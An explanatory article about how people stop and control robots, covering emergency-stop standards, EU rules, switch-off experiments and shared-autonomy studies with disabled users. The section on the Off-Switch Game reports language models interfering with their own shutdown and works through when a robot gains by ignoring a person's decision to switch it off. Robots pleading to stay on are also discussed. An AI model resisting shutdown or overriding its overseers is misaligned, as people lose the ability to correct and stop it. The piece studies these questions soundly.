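The way such robots keep their balance may partly explain why this one was hard to restrain. TechCrunch's *Employees had to restrain a dancing humanoid robot after it went wild* tentatively identified it as an X2, a robot made by the Chinese company AgiBot that is 1.31 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. AgiBot explains in its manual that the joints of a standing X2 strongly resist disturbances and the robot returns to its posture. It resists even more when it walks. Like a robot arm's software, the X2's software treats a pull as an error to correct, so the harder the staff pulled, the harder the motors would have worked against them.

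AgiBot also forbids handling the robot while it is running and recommends keeping everyone at least a metre away. The X2's arms reach about 44 cm, not counting the hands, so a robot with a metre of free space could not have touched the table. Once staff had allowed it less space, the only way they could stop it without breaking the manual's rules was to use its controls.

Something similar may have happened in a Russian electronics shop. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, describes a humanoid that kicked and punched a customer who had pushed it. Several staff had to restrain it and switch it off. The entry calls this an attack, but a two-legged robot has to move its limbs quickly to stay upright after a push, which could look like kicking to a bystander. The entry is too brief to show whether the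 robot was attacking the customer or trying to keep its balance.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

Engineers distinguish between emergency stops, which people trigger when something has gone wrong, and protective stops, which the machine usually triggers itself, for example when a sensor detects someone too close. The international standard ISO 13850 requires that a single human action triggers an emergency stop and that the stop takes priority over all other functions. Releasing the emergency stop button must not restart the machine. After a protective stop, the machine may resume work once the person has moved away.

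In Cupertino, a protective stop could have ended the dance before anyone had to grab the robot. But the standard X2 has only a colour camera, which AgiBot provides for interacting with people. The X2 Ultra adds a laser scanner and a depth camera, which measure distance directly. Without such sensors, a robot has little information about whether its hand is about to hit a table, so the people around it have to notice the danger.

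A separate standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power:

| Category | What happens | A wheelchair moving at 1 m/s | A dancing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | The brakes clamp and the chair jerks to a halt | The joints go limp and the robot falls |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the motors lose power | The chair slows over half a metre, then the brakes clamp | The robot sits or kneels, then its joints go limp |
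| 2 | The machine stops under control and the motors keep their power | The chair slows over half a metre and the motors hold it still | The robot stops dancing and keeps its balance |

ISO 13850 allows only stop categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, both of which end with power cut to the machine's actuators. A machine that still has power may start moving again if its software is faulty, and faulty software may be the reason somebody pressed the button.

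### When the stop makes the robot fall

This rule suits most factory machines, because a conveyor belt or a robot arm with brakes stays where it is when it loses power. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors constantly make small corrections. The first row of the table shows why a category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors, is much more hazardous for a humanoid than for a wheelchair.

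AgiBot warns that an emergency stop cuts the force in all the X2's joints and makes the robot collapse, and it tells operators to use the stop only in an emergency. If a rigid pole as tall as the X2 tipped over, its top would hit the floor at about 6 m/s. A robot with limp joints folds up and lands more gently, but the X2 weighs 35 kilograms and can still hurt a child or knock over a pan when it falls. A humanoid that is 1.7 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms releases about 2.6 times as much energy in a fall as the X2 does.

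Diners in a hot-pot restaurant cook in boiling broth at their tables. If one of the three employees had triggered an emergency stop beside the table, the robot would have gone limp, and the other two would suddenly have had to hold it up next to the broth. Pulling the robot away first may therefore have been sensible, even if the employees did so only because they could not find the control.

A gentler option is damping, in which the joints resist movement in any direction but no longer follow commands, so the robot sinks instead of dropping. For a planned shutdown, AgiBot recommends putting the X2 into damping mode before removing all force from the joints. Rainbow Robotics, a South Korean company, uses damping for the emergency stop of its four-legged RBQ robot, and the robot may then settle to the ground. In its *Emergency stop procedures*, the company still tells people to allow a stopping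 distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and more on slopes.

A category 1 stop could let a humanoid kneel before it loses power. If kneeling takes two seconds and the robot's arms swing once a second, they may hit someone twice more before they go limp. Kneeling also requires working software and sensors. A designer could add a separate timer that cuts the power after two seconds, whether or not the robot has knelt. The robot might still fall, but only if the controlled stop had failed.

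### Finding the control in time

The risk of a fall also helps explain why a humanoid's stop function can be hard to use. In AgiBot's app, the user has to press a button in the corner of the screen and then confirm. The confirmation helps prevent an accidental tap from dropping an expensive robot on the floor, but it adds to the delay in an emergency. The user may first have to unlock her phone, open the app and wait for it to connect, while the robot keeps moving.

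The X2's handheld remote, a games controller, is quicker for someone who knows the button combinations. Pressing L1, R1 and Create together triggers the emergency stop. L2, R2 and Create start damping, while Create, R1 and the triangle button make the robot wave its right arm. An employee who half remembers the emergency stop combination could easily make the robot wave instead of stopping it. AgiBot also warns that the robot may not switch modes properly if the controller's battery is low.

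People also cannot quickly cut the power at the robot itself. The power button is on the battery in its back, and shutting it down takes a short press followed by a press of about five seconds. RBQ, by contrast, has an emergency button on its rear, so a bystander can stop it without a phone or training, but she has to get close to it while it is moving.

Many disabled people would be unable to stop the X2 with any of its controls. Someone who can use only one hand may be unable to press three buttons at once, and someone who drives a wheelchair with a sip-and-puff device can't use the remote at all. The manual lists spoken commands for hugging, singing and head-scratching, but none for an emergency stop. Voice also has the lowest priority of the robot's three control channels, after the remote and the app.

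KTVU describes the Cupertino robot freezing in mid-move. If it was an X2, this suggests that nobody used the emergency stop, which would have made it collapse unless staff were holding it up. They may instead have ended the dance or put the robot into a mode that locks its joints. Joanna Stern, an analyst for NBC News, said that the robot had to have a kill switch, but that the servers did not seem to know how to use it. According to Briefly's *The robot that went on the fritz while dancing at Haidilao*, this was the chain's only US branch with such a robot, so the staff had no colleagues nearby with experience of stopping one.

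TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn't go rogue* argues that turning a robot off should be "obvious, immediate, and practiced". Staff need practice because they can't tell from a clearly marked button whether the robot will freeze or fall when they press it. But only employees are trained, and the person nearest to the robot may be a diner.

### What standards and laws require

The main international safety standard for robots outside factories is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things or carry people. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a second edition that covers service robots in personal and commercial use, so it should suit a restaurant robot better. The second edition excludes industrial and medical applications, so it may not cover a wheelchair-mounted arm sold as a medical device.

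ISO registered the new edition as a final draft in July 2025, and the draft was still awaiting approval in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, its page for a webinar on the changes. UL 3300 is a North American standard whose scope includes entertainment robots.

Neither edition of ISO 13482 was written mainly for humanoids that can fall. ISO is planning a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. It should address the conflict between cutting a robot's power and keeping it standing. However, it is planned only for industrial robots, so a humanoid that dances for diners would not have to meet it, even if it were mechanically identical to an industrial robot.

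Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Like the directive, the regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that people can clearly identify and quickly reach. The device must stop the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks.

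Those last two demands conflict for a humanoid, since the fastest stop may drop it on someone. The regulation doesn't require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk, and a manufacturer might try to use this exemption for a robot that falls over when stopped. But the manufacturer would still have to provide an ordinary control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop. The manufacturer would also find it hard to argue that an unmarked combination of three buttons meets the requirement to be clearly identifiable.

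Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in it or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This suits legged robots better than a requirement to cut the power, because a legged robot that loses power can collapse onto someone. But in a restaurant the overseers would be the staff, so Article 14 does not require that every diner within reach of the robot's arms be able to stop it.

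The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, changes how this rule applies to robots. Under the original AI Act, an AI safety component of a machine, such as software that detects people and stops a robot, could have had to satisfy both that Act and the Machinery Regulation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amendment removes this overlap by moving machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act's high-risk obligations no longer apply directly. When negotiators agreed on a draft in May, Ahmadi and Haas (2026) expected significant changes for autonomous machines and robots in particular.

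Article 14 will therefore not apply directly to such a component in a robot sold as machinery. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, products that remain in Section A must meet the AI Act's own requirements from the same date. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, is 2 December 2027.

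The amendment leaves a period of up to 18 months in which the new machinery rules apply without the AI-specific ones. The machinery rules already require an emergency stop for machines with or without AI, so the gap matters less for stopping a robot than it might seem. They also cover a case that Article 14 might have missed, in which a robot can break a table during a preprogrammed dance that need not involve a high-risk AI system, or any AI at all.

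### When the robot asks to stay on

People who know where the switch is may still hesitate to use it. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested this in *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007). Participants played a game with iCat, a cat-like tabletop robot that gave them good or poor advice in an agreeable or disagreeable manner. The experimenters then told them to switch it off, having explained that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. The robot pleaded with them not to. Participants hesitated for 34.5 seconds on average when the robot had been agreeable and given good advice, and for 11.8 seconds when it had been disagreeable and given poor advice.

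In *Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interacting Humans from Switching the Robot Off?* (2018), Aike Horstmann and colleagues let 85 people choose whether to switch off a Nao robot. The participants first planned a week's schedule and played a question game with the robot, which chatted like a person with half of them and behaved more like a machine with the other half. The experimenter then told each participant that they could switch it off if they liked. With about half the participants, the robot called out "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was afraid of the dark.

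Of the 43 people whose robot asked not to be switched off, 13 left it on, significantly more than when the robot said nothing. Some said they felt sorry for it, and others did not want to go against its request. Those who did switch it off took about twice as long as people whose robot had said nothing. With so few participants, the proportion of people who would leave such a robot on could plausibly be from 19 to 45 per cent.

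In both experiments, people treated switching off a robot as more than operating a piece of hardware, but the results suggest different reasons. Bartneck and colleagues' participants hesitated longest with the clever, agreeable robot. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, people hesitated longest when a machine-like robot suddenly pleaded, perhaps because the plea surprised them. The later study compared pleading with silence, while all of Bartneck's participants heard the robot plead, so it was not a replication. Briggs and Scheutz's experiment with the tower of cans supports the broader finding, since a third to a half of their participants gave up when a robot protested.

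None of these people had much reason to insist, since they lost nothing by leaving Nao on and the experimenter had said the choice was theirs. The Cupertino staff, by contrast, would almost certainly have kept searching for the controls even if the robot had said it was afraid of the dark. A plea is more likely to matter when the reason for switching a robot off is real but not urgent. For example, a woman might want to turn off her companion robot at night because it has a camera in her bedroom. If it tells her every evening that it is frightened, she may leave it on, and the company that wrote the line may profit from the extra hours of use.

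A robot's objection can be useful when it contains information. For example, a robot that is halfway through lifting someone should point out that switching it off now would drop her. But the Nao's claim that it was afraid of the dark gave participants a false reason to leave it on. A person who acts on that reason is still free to press the button, but she has made her decision under a false impression.

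### When a robot does better by leaving the switch alone

The Cupertino robot did not choose to keep dancing. A robot that chooses its own actions to complete a task could have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. In experiments, some language models controlling robots have already interfered with their own shutdown.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) analysed this problem in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot wants what is best for a person but is unsure whether she would want it to take a particular action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide whether to switch it off. If it waits and she does nothing, it goes ahead.

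Suppose a robot is about to throw away a pile of papers on a woman's table. It estimates a probability of 0.7 that the papers are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth 10 points to her, and 0.3 that she needs them, in which case it costs her 10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Then

acting at once = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

waiting, if she never makes a mistake = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot does better by waiting, because she will stop it in exactly the cases where the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If U is the action's value to the person, the benefit of leaving the decision to someone faultless is

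benefit = expected value of max(U, 0) − max(expected value of U, 0)

The robot's gain from letting her decide is never negative, and here it is 7 − 4 = 3. The gain falls to zero if the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad, because it then learns nothing new from her decision. The robot's uncertainty about what she wants therefore gives it a reason to leave her in control of the switch.

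People do make mistakes, though. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the papers are rubbish or not. Then

waiting = 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−10) = 7 − 10e

If she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 6, still better than acting at once. At e = 0.3, waiting and acting at once are worth the same, and above that the robot does better by ignoring her. When gains and losses are equal and the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, it should wait as long as she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

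An overconfident robot will apply this rule badly. Suppose it believes the papers are rubbish with probability 0.95, when the true figure in such cases is 0.7. It calculates that acting is worth 9 and that waiting for the decision of a woman who errs one time in ten is worth 8.5, so it throws the papers away. On average, this gets her 4 points instead of the 6 she would have got if it had waited. The same happens if the robot is right about the papers but overestimates how often she makes mistakes.

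Later work has questioned other assumptions. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth points out that a robot may not value new information in the way the proof requires, or be certain that waiting will reveal the person's actual preferences. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues studied a version in which the robot and the person each see only part of the situation. They found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For example, it may have read the whole pile of papers while she can see only the top sheet. But she may want to keep a letter for reasons that are not written in it, so the robot's extra information may not justify ignoring her.

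The original game also assumes that she loses nothing by switching the robot off. If the robot is a humanoid that falls over when she stops it, she might lose 5 points. Waiting is then worth 5.5 − 12e, while acting at once is still worth 4. The robot does better by ignoring her if she errs more than one time in eight, compared with three times in ten before. By this calculation, a humanoid that can sit down safely when someone stops it would have more reason to let her stop it.

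## How much control people want and which designs leave it with them

In the off-switch game, a person's control matters only for the results it brings. People may also want control for its own sake and accept slower or clumsier results to keep it. Researchers study this by measuring people's sense of agency, or feeling of control, and by asking which robots they prefer to use. The two measures can give different results, since someone may be happy to give up control over a chore.

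A person can have a strong sense of agency without being able to carry out her decisions. The woman in the wheelchair may feel in control of a robotic arm that was going to reach for the mug anyway. She may not find out that it doesn't respond to her choices until she wants the glass instead.

### How researchers measure the feeling of control

The simplest way to measure people's sense of agency is a questionnaire. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, asked people who had just moved a robot arm how far they agreed with four statements, including "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked six questions about control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility.

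The same robot can score differently on the two questionnaires. Someone who tells a robot to make tea and leaves it to work has made the decision, but she would have to disagree that she was causing the movement she saw. A low score on Collier and colleagues' questionnaire may therefore mean only that the robot carried out the movement. Answers to any questionnaire also depend on memory and on what participants think the experimenter wants to hear.

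Another method, intentional binding, uses time judgments instead of questions about control. The participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay shorter when they caused the tone. Suppose the true delay is 400 milliseconds, and a woman estimates 380 when a machine presses the key and 310 when she presses it. The 70-millisecond difference is the binding effect. If it shrinks to 30 when she does the task with a robot, psychologists infer that she feels less like the cause. In another version, she watches a clock hand and reports where it was at the key press or the tone.

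Measuring intentional binding requires a distinct action and an effect that follows almost at once. A joystick push that lasts ten seconds has no clear moment of action, and nobody can judge in milliseconds how long a robot took to fetch a mug from the kitchen. Binding also shows only that a person linked a key press to a tone, and they may not have wanted the tone. Yang and colleagues point to research that questions whether such measures predict how users fare.

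In their 2026 review, Glawe and colleagues found seven studies that measured people's sense of agency with robots. Five used intentional binding and three used questionnaires (one used both). Two of the three questionnaires consisted of a single question about control. The other 15 studies measured autonomy, more than half of them as a psychological need to act willingly and in line with one's values. None of the 22 examined how sense of agency and autonomy are related, so it is unclear whether a robot that strengthens people's feeling of causing an effect also leaves them freer to live as they want.

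### More assistance and a weaker sense of agency

Collier and colleagues had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. They set the robot's share of control, the arbitration weight, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling the participants which. The software blended the directions of the person's and the robot's commands, but the joystick alone set the speed. The arm therefore stopped if the person let go, even when the robot chose the whole path.

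As the robot's share of control rose, people reported a weaker sense of agency on all four statements, and the gripper took a shorter path to the can. Across the trials, the correlation between sense of agency and path length was 0.52, so each accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation in the other.

The software knew which object the participants had to grasp, so wrong guesses cannot explain why they felt less in control of the arm. The improvement in performance is less informative. The robot's own command always pointed straight at the can, so giving that command more weight shortened the path almost by definition.

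Assistance did not always take away people's sense of agency. In some trials where the robot had a high share of control, the path was close to the shortest possible and the person's average rating was still above neutral. One reason may be that the arm sometimes moved in nearly the same direction as the person's command. Collier and colleagues measured the difference between the two directions as an angle. Suppose the woman pushes left while the robot's command points forward. With equal shares, the arm moves 45 degrees away from her command, and with a share of 0.75 for the robot, about 72 degrees. If both commands point left, the angle is zero whatever the shares.

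Larger angles went with lower ratings, so Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could use the angle to monitor one part of its user's sense of agency as she works. But when a safety filter stops the arm, the arm has no direction to compare with hers. In most programming languages their formula then returns zero, the same value as for perfect agreement, so a robot that relied on the angle would detect overrides but miss obstructions.

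Participants could usually tell when the robot's share of the steering differed by 0.2, but most could not detect a difference of 0.1. A designer could therefore raise the robot's share in steps of 0.1 that users would probably not notice, and ten such steps would take someone from steering alone to having no say in the direction.

In the second part of the experiment, participants used a dial to set the robot's share of control while they grasped a water bottle or lifted a golf ball off a tee. In 54 per cent of the 192 trials, the average share was at or near 0.5, and in 20 per cent it was around 1. People steered entirely without assistance in only 5 per cent, although doing so had given them the strongest sense of agency. They knew that speed didn't matter, so they weren't accepting help just to finish sooner.

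However, the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of the trials participants never changed it during the task. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced people and that using the dial took attention. The result is stronger evidence that people keep a default setting than that they want half the control. More than half of the participants were aged 18 to 24. Collier and colleagues also warn against applying the findings directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently.

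### What disabled users preferred

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (2016), an early study of adjustable assistance, Gopinath, Jain and Argall let 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, tune how a robot arm shared control with them. Everyone settled on a setting. According to Collier and colleagues, participants chose settings that performed worse on the usual measures, even after trying the best-performing setting.

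Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, studied ten people with spinal cord injuries over three weeks. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues describe the procedure in an earlier report on the same trial, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*. Most participants could not grasp any of the six test objects without help. The researchers randomly assigned each person to manual or automatic control of a robot arm. The manual group directed every movement and rotation of the gripper. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm fetched it.

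By the end, both groups took about the same time to finish, and the automatic group needed significantly less effort. But Collier and colleagues report that the manual group's average satisfaction was higher.

Practice may explain part of this. Over the three weeks, the manual group became faster and needed fewer commands, while the automatic group mainly became more consistent. The satisfaction questionnaire covered the device's effect on people's competence, adaptability and self-esteem, and someone who has mastered a difficult machine has good reason to rate it highly on competence. The benefit is real, but it might fade after a year of steering the arm to every cup. Each participant also used only one kind of control, so the scores do not show which they would have chosen.

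In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had ten people with mobility impairments compare several ways of controlling a robot arm that fed them fruit from a fork. In the least automated mode, the person chose the fruit, the angle at which the fork speared it, the angle at which it entered their mouth, and when the robot brought it. Three other modes each automated one of the last three choices, sometimes with a deliberate error. Eight more people judged the modes from videos.

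Neither group showed a significant preference for any level of automation. The people who used the robot found the step-by-step mode more work than the fully automatic feeding they had tried earlier, and automating one step did not help. The number of choices may explain this. A 30-bite meal requires 120 choices in the step-by-step mode, 90 with one step automated, and 30 with everything automated except the choice of fruit.

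Some participants knew which choices they wanted to keep. One, with an injury at the very top of the spinal cord, disliked the step-by-step mode. This participant wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything except its speed. Another wanted the robot to feed them automatically and ask how to proceed if something went wrong. Both preferences fit Formosa's point that people can gain by handing over choices they don't care about.

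On average, participants would also accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30 per cent of the time and making errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25 per cent of the time. People with more severe impairments rated the robot's usefulness significantly higher. For them, the alternative may be waiting for someone to feed them. One participant, who had access to a robot arm without any automation, said that getting a single piece of fruit to his mouth with it took about 45 minutes. A trial with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' robot took about a minute and a half.

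### Who programs the robot

People who want to hand over the details may still care who decides them. Yang and colleagues asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of Stretch, a wheeled robot with an extending arm. The first acted autonomously on its manufacturer's program. The second learned from its user's demonstrations and then acted autonomously. A hired operator steered the third remotely, and the user steered the fourth. Participants watched a 90-second video of Stretch at work, read a description of each version and rated it from 1 to 5 on the six questions about agency.

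The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings:

rating = 3.365 − 0.865 × A − 1.996 × T + 0.980 × A × T

Here A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, T is 1 if a third party programs or operates it, and each is otherwise 0. All three terms apply to the robot that its manufacturer programs, so the change is −0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 = −1.881. Only the first term applies to the robot that its user programs, so the change is −0.865.

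| Robot | Change in rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user steers it | 0 | 3.37 |
| The user programs it | −0.87 | 2.50 |
| The manufacturer programs it | −1.88 | 1.48 |
| A hired operator steers it | −2.00 | 1.37 |

By this estimate, an autonomous robot reduces people's sense of agency less than half as much if they program it themselves. Once a third party is involved, the robot's autonomy makes little difference, because the terms −0.865 and +0.980 almost cancel out. People's ratings differed greatly between two equally autonomous robots, which is further evidence against the zero-sum view.

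Yang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that user programming "highly preserved" the sense of agency, because a rating of 2.50 is below the midpoint of the scale. The user-programmed robot also came with a controller that let its user take over. The manufacturer's robot had no such controller and could start chores without a command. The difference of about one point between the robots' ratings could come from the programming, the controller, or the ability to start chores without a command. To isolate the effect of programming, an experiment would have to give both robots the same controller and have both wait for a command.

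Trust in the third party also mattered, adding 1.25 points to the full model's prediction. This raises the prediction to 2.62 for the remotely operated robot, slightly above that for the robot the user programs, and to 2.73 for the manufacturer's robot. The 1.25-point estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 0.5 to 2 points, but it suggests that people who trust whoever runs the robot may gain little from programming it themselves.

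Participants then ranked the four robots for particular tasks. They favoured the two autonomous versions for watering plants and fetching the mail while they were away. The robot they steered themselves most often ranked first for feeding a dog or playing board games with an ill mother. Some preferred a human operator to a robot they had programmed, because they wanted a person to be involved. Participants overwhelmingly chose to steer the robot themselves for fetching medicine after surgery or making a snack for a child with allergies, and they ranked the manufacturer's robot last.

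People did not always choose the robot that gave them the strongest sense of agency. They wanted more control when a mistake could do more harm, but some participants doubted that they could steer well enough to prevent mistakes. Someone using a robot to fetch her tablets after an operation, for example, may not be well enough to guide its gripper.

The sample makes it hard to apply these results to the people most likely to need such a robot. All 21 participants were between 18 and 34, 18 were women, and nearly all had been to college. They had little experience with robots and used none in the study. They may have imagined steering a robot without considering that a task involving a piece of fruit can take 45 minutes. Yang and colleagues call for research with physically disabled people and with working robots.

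### Findings from other kinds of robot

Glawe and colleagues' review cannot fill this gap, because it left out robots that need a human operator, such as most wheelchair-mounted arms. In two experiments the review covered, people had a weaker sense of agency when they did a task with a robot than when they did it alone. In a third, their sense of agency was weaker when a person or a robot gave them instructions than when nobody did.

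Small design details could also affect how much control people felt they had. Pedestrians' sense of agency rose when a delivery robot displayed its own predicted path and fell when it displayed the path it predicted for them. They felt pressure to follow that path, although nobody had told them to. Most studies in the review were short and took place in laboratories, so they provide little evidence about how someone feels after living with a robot for a year.

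### Asking first or acting unless the person objects

A robot that asks before it acts does nothing until the person answers, and the questions can become a burden. Suppose the woman in the wheelchair takes 15 seconds to answer and three minutes to correct a wrong drink. Asking saves her time only if the robot would otherwise be wrong more than one time in twelve. If she takes a minute to answer, the robot would have to be wrong more than one time in three for asking to save her time.

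A robot that only minimised its users' time would consult slow speakers less often, because asking them takes longer, and would bring them the wrong drink more often. To leave the decision with them, its designer has to treat being asked as valuable in itself, apart from any time it saves. The designer can also make answering easier. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments, people preferred to use their voices when they ate alone and a tablet or switch when they ate with others, where a talking robot could interrupt the conversation.

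A robot that asks permission before acting fails people who cannot answer reliably. If it needs a "yes" before it calls an ambulance, it will never call one for someone who is unconscious. Here it is better for the robot to act unless the person objects, because she then needs to respond only if the call is a mistake.

A robot that acts unless the person objects demands less effort from her, but the method she uses to answer may be too slow for her to object in time. Suppose she selects options with a single switch while a screen highlights each of five in turn for two seconds. If "cancel" comes last, it lights up after eight seconds. If she also needs three seconds to understand the announcement before the highlighting begins, she cannot select "cancel" until eleven seconds have passed, which is too late for a ten-second limit. The robot then counts her silence as consent, even though her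 judgement is sound.

Putting "cancel" first would help her, and so would a time limit based on her own response times. Neither helps a deaf person who misses a spoken announcement or someone with dementia who doesn't realise that silence means yes. Others may be reluctant to contradict the robot. Silence is too weak a sign of agreement for an action that can't be undone, such as throwing away papers. It is more acceptable for one that the robot can easily reverse, such as fetching a glass.

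Older adults seem willing to put in some effort to stay involved. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* describes research in which they tried two levels of robot autonomy, both of which kept them involved. They completed the tasks at both levels and generally preferred the one that gave them a more active role.

### Robots that people program or adjust themselves

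Programming a robot moves the user's effort to the beginning. If she spends 45 minutes teaching it to fetch a mug, and this saves her five minutes each time, she recovers the time after nine mugs. Once taught, the robot can work without asking her questions, but she still needs a way to cancel because the program carries out a decision she made earlier. If she programmed coffee for eight, she may not want it on a morning when she wants to sleep until nine.

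Someone with paralysed arms can't teach a robot a task by demonstrating it. According to *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, users of the Stretch robot can instead store a sequence of its movements through a web page. Someone who steers slowly would then have to guide the arm to the shelf only once, but a user who can't steer at all still needs a relative or technician to program the robot. That makes the helper a third party in Yang and colleagues' sense, and the user may lose the benefit of programming unless she trusts the helper.

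With adjustable autonomy, the user decides how much the robot does and can change this during the task. She might let the arm cross the room by itself, then take over herself near a crowded table. This suits people whose strength varies during the day. But she has to notice that she needs a different setting and select it while working. Collier and colleagues' participants noticeably changed the setting during only 16 per cent of trials, so how much control people have will often depend on the designer's default.

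A separate dial is also useless to someone who needs her only working hand for the joystick, or who controls everything through one straw. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* proposes that robots adapt their level of autonomy to the user. She then wouldn't need a dial, but if the robot adjusts without asking, she no longer decides how much control she has. A robot could instead suggest a change and remember her answer or, as the feeding participant suggested, ask only after it has failed.

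### Robots that respond to natural cues

In the newest of these designs, an autonomous robot adjusts its actions to the person's ordinary behaviour, such as chewing or talking, without needing a deliberate signal. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) call this implicit control in *Control Without Control*, and hope it will let people feel in control even when they have no explicit way to give commands.

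WAFFLE and CRAFTT are robots that feed people. WAFFLE uses glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone that picks up vibrations from chewing and speech. It pauses while the wearer is busy and brings the next bite when she seems ready. CRAFTT uses a camera to monitor the person's face, head and gaze for signs of discomfort, then changes how fast it approaches and how far from her mouth it stops.

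Seventeen people, two of them with motor impairments, compared WAFFLE with a robot that waited for them to open their mouths and one that fed them at fixed intervals. Another 26 people, none with motor impairments, compared CRAFTT with a version that did not adapt. Gupta and colleagues then analysed the participants' written and spoken comments. All 11 comments about workload described less effort. Of the 30 comments about how the robots responded, 24 described feeling in control when the robot seemed to react to the person.

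These figures leave out participants who didn't mention the subject, and only one researcher sorted each robot's comments. CRAFTT's participants were asked only which version they would continue with and why, not about control. Someone who says a robot "understands" her may be describing comfort more than control.

Errors also brought back some of the effort. WAFFLE sometimes failed to detect that people were still chewing, so users had to watch it, and some felt they had to keep unnaturally still. A few participants preferred to signal by opening their mouths because that signal was clear. Others preferred the non-adaptive version of CRAFTT because it was more consistent.

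Implicit control could help someone who tires easily or cannot press a button while eating, but it may not work for someone whose face or movements lack the signs the software is designed to detect. Parkinson's disease can make a face less expressive, so CRAFTT might fail to detect a user's discomfort. Chewing may also be irregular in people who have trouble swallowing. The studies included only two disabled participants, so they cannot show how often such failures would happen.

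A person can also feel in control of such a robot without having the power to stop it. One participant felt able to stop CRAFTT with facial reactions, but if the camera misses a grimace, the robot keeps bringing the food closer. Gupta and colleagues mention that designers can combine implicit control with an explicit safety override. Such an override should be a requirement for any robot that puts a fork or spoon near someone's mouth, and the particular user has to be able to operate it.

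### Design guidelines and how far anyone has tested them

In *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, Wilson (2022) proposes broader guidelines for robots that help through conversation. He says such a robot must recognise a person's needs, goals and preferences, adapt its help to her, and explain its intentions and actions. He argues that giving her too little help can limit her autonomy as much as giving her too much, because she may be unable to finish what she wants to do.

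His design, called Assist, estimates from speech and gaze how much help someone needs, on a five-level scale from working smoothly to asking the robot outright for help. The robot then chooses among four levels of help, from encouragement to pointing at the next step. For example, if the woman looks back and forth between the robot and her work, she may only want to know that she has done it right. The robot should then confirm this and not tell her what to do next.

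Reading such cues could help people who are too shy to ask, but it could also lead to unwanted help. Wilson describes a project in which designers with visual impairments rejected the idea that a guide robot should approach anyone who seemed to need guidance. They wanted to decide whether and when to accept help. A robot could leave that choice to people by offering help once and waiting for an answer.

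Wilson presents Assist as an example and reports no test of whether it supports people's autonomy. He says the field still lacks measures for this. One simple measure would be to ask people first what they want to do, then record whether they managed it with the robot and how long it took. This would record a failure when someone felt in control but never got her mug, which a questionnaire about agency might miss.

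*A Psychological Need-Fulfillment Perspective for Designing Social Robots that Support Well-Being* (Janssen and Schadenberg, 2024) offers more detailed guidelines, based on a theory that autonomy, competence and connection with others are basic psychological needs. The guidelines are conceptual. None of the 22 studies that Glawe and colleagues reviewed applied them, but some tested similar ideas. In the most encouraging one, a robot played an educational game with children who had diabetes. It let them choose whether to continue, acknowledged their moods and used situations from their own lives. The children reported significantly more autonomy.

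| Guideline | Evidence in the 22 studies |
|---|---|
| Offer different ways to interact, such as speech or a tablet | Some support from a user test of an assistive arm, without a comparison group |
| Avoid controlling language, such as "must" and "should" | Indirect support from the delivery robot that displayed pedestrians' paths |
| Let people choose what the robot does | Support from the diabetes game, but choice alone had no clear effect with a learning companion |
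| Acknowledge negative feelings and give reasons for tasks | Support from the diabetes game, which combined both with choices |
| Prevent people from relying on the robot too much | Interviews in which people described the risk |

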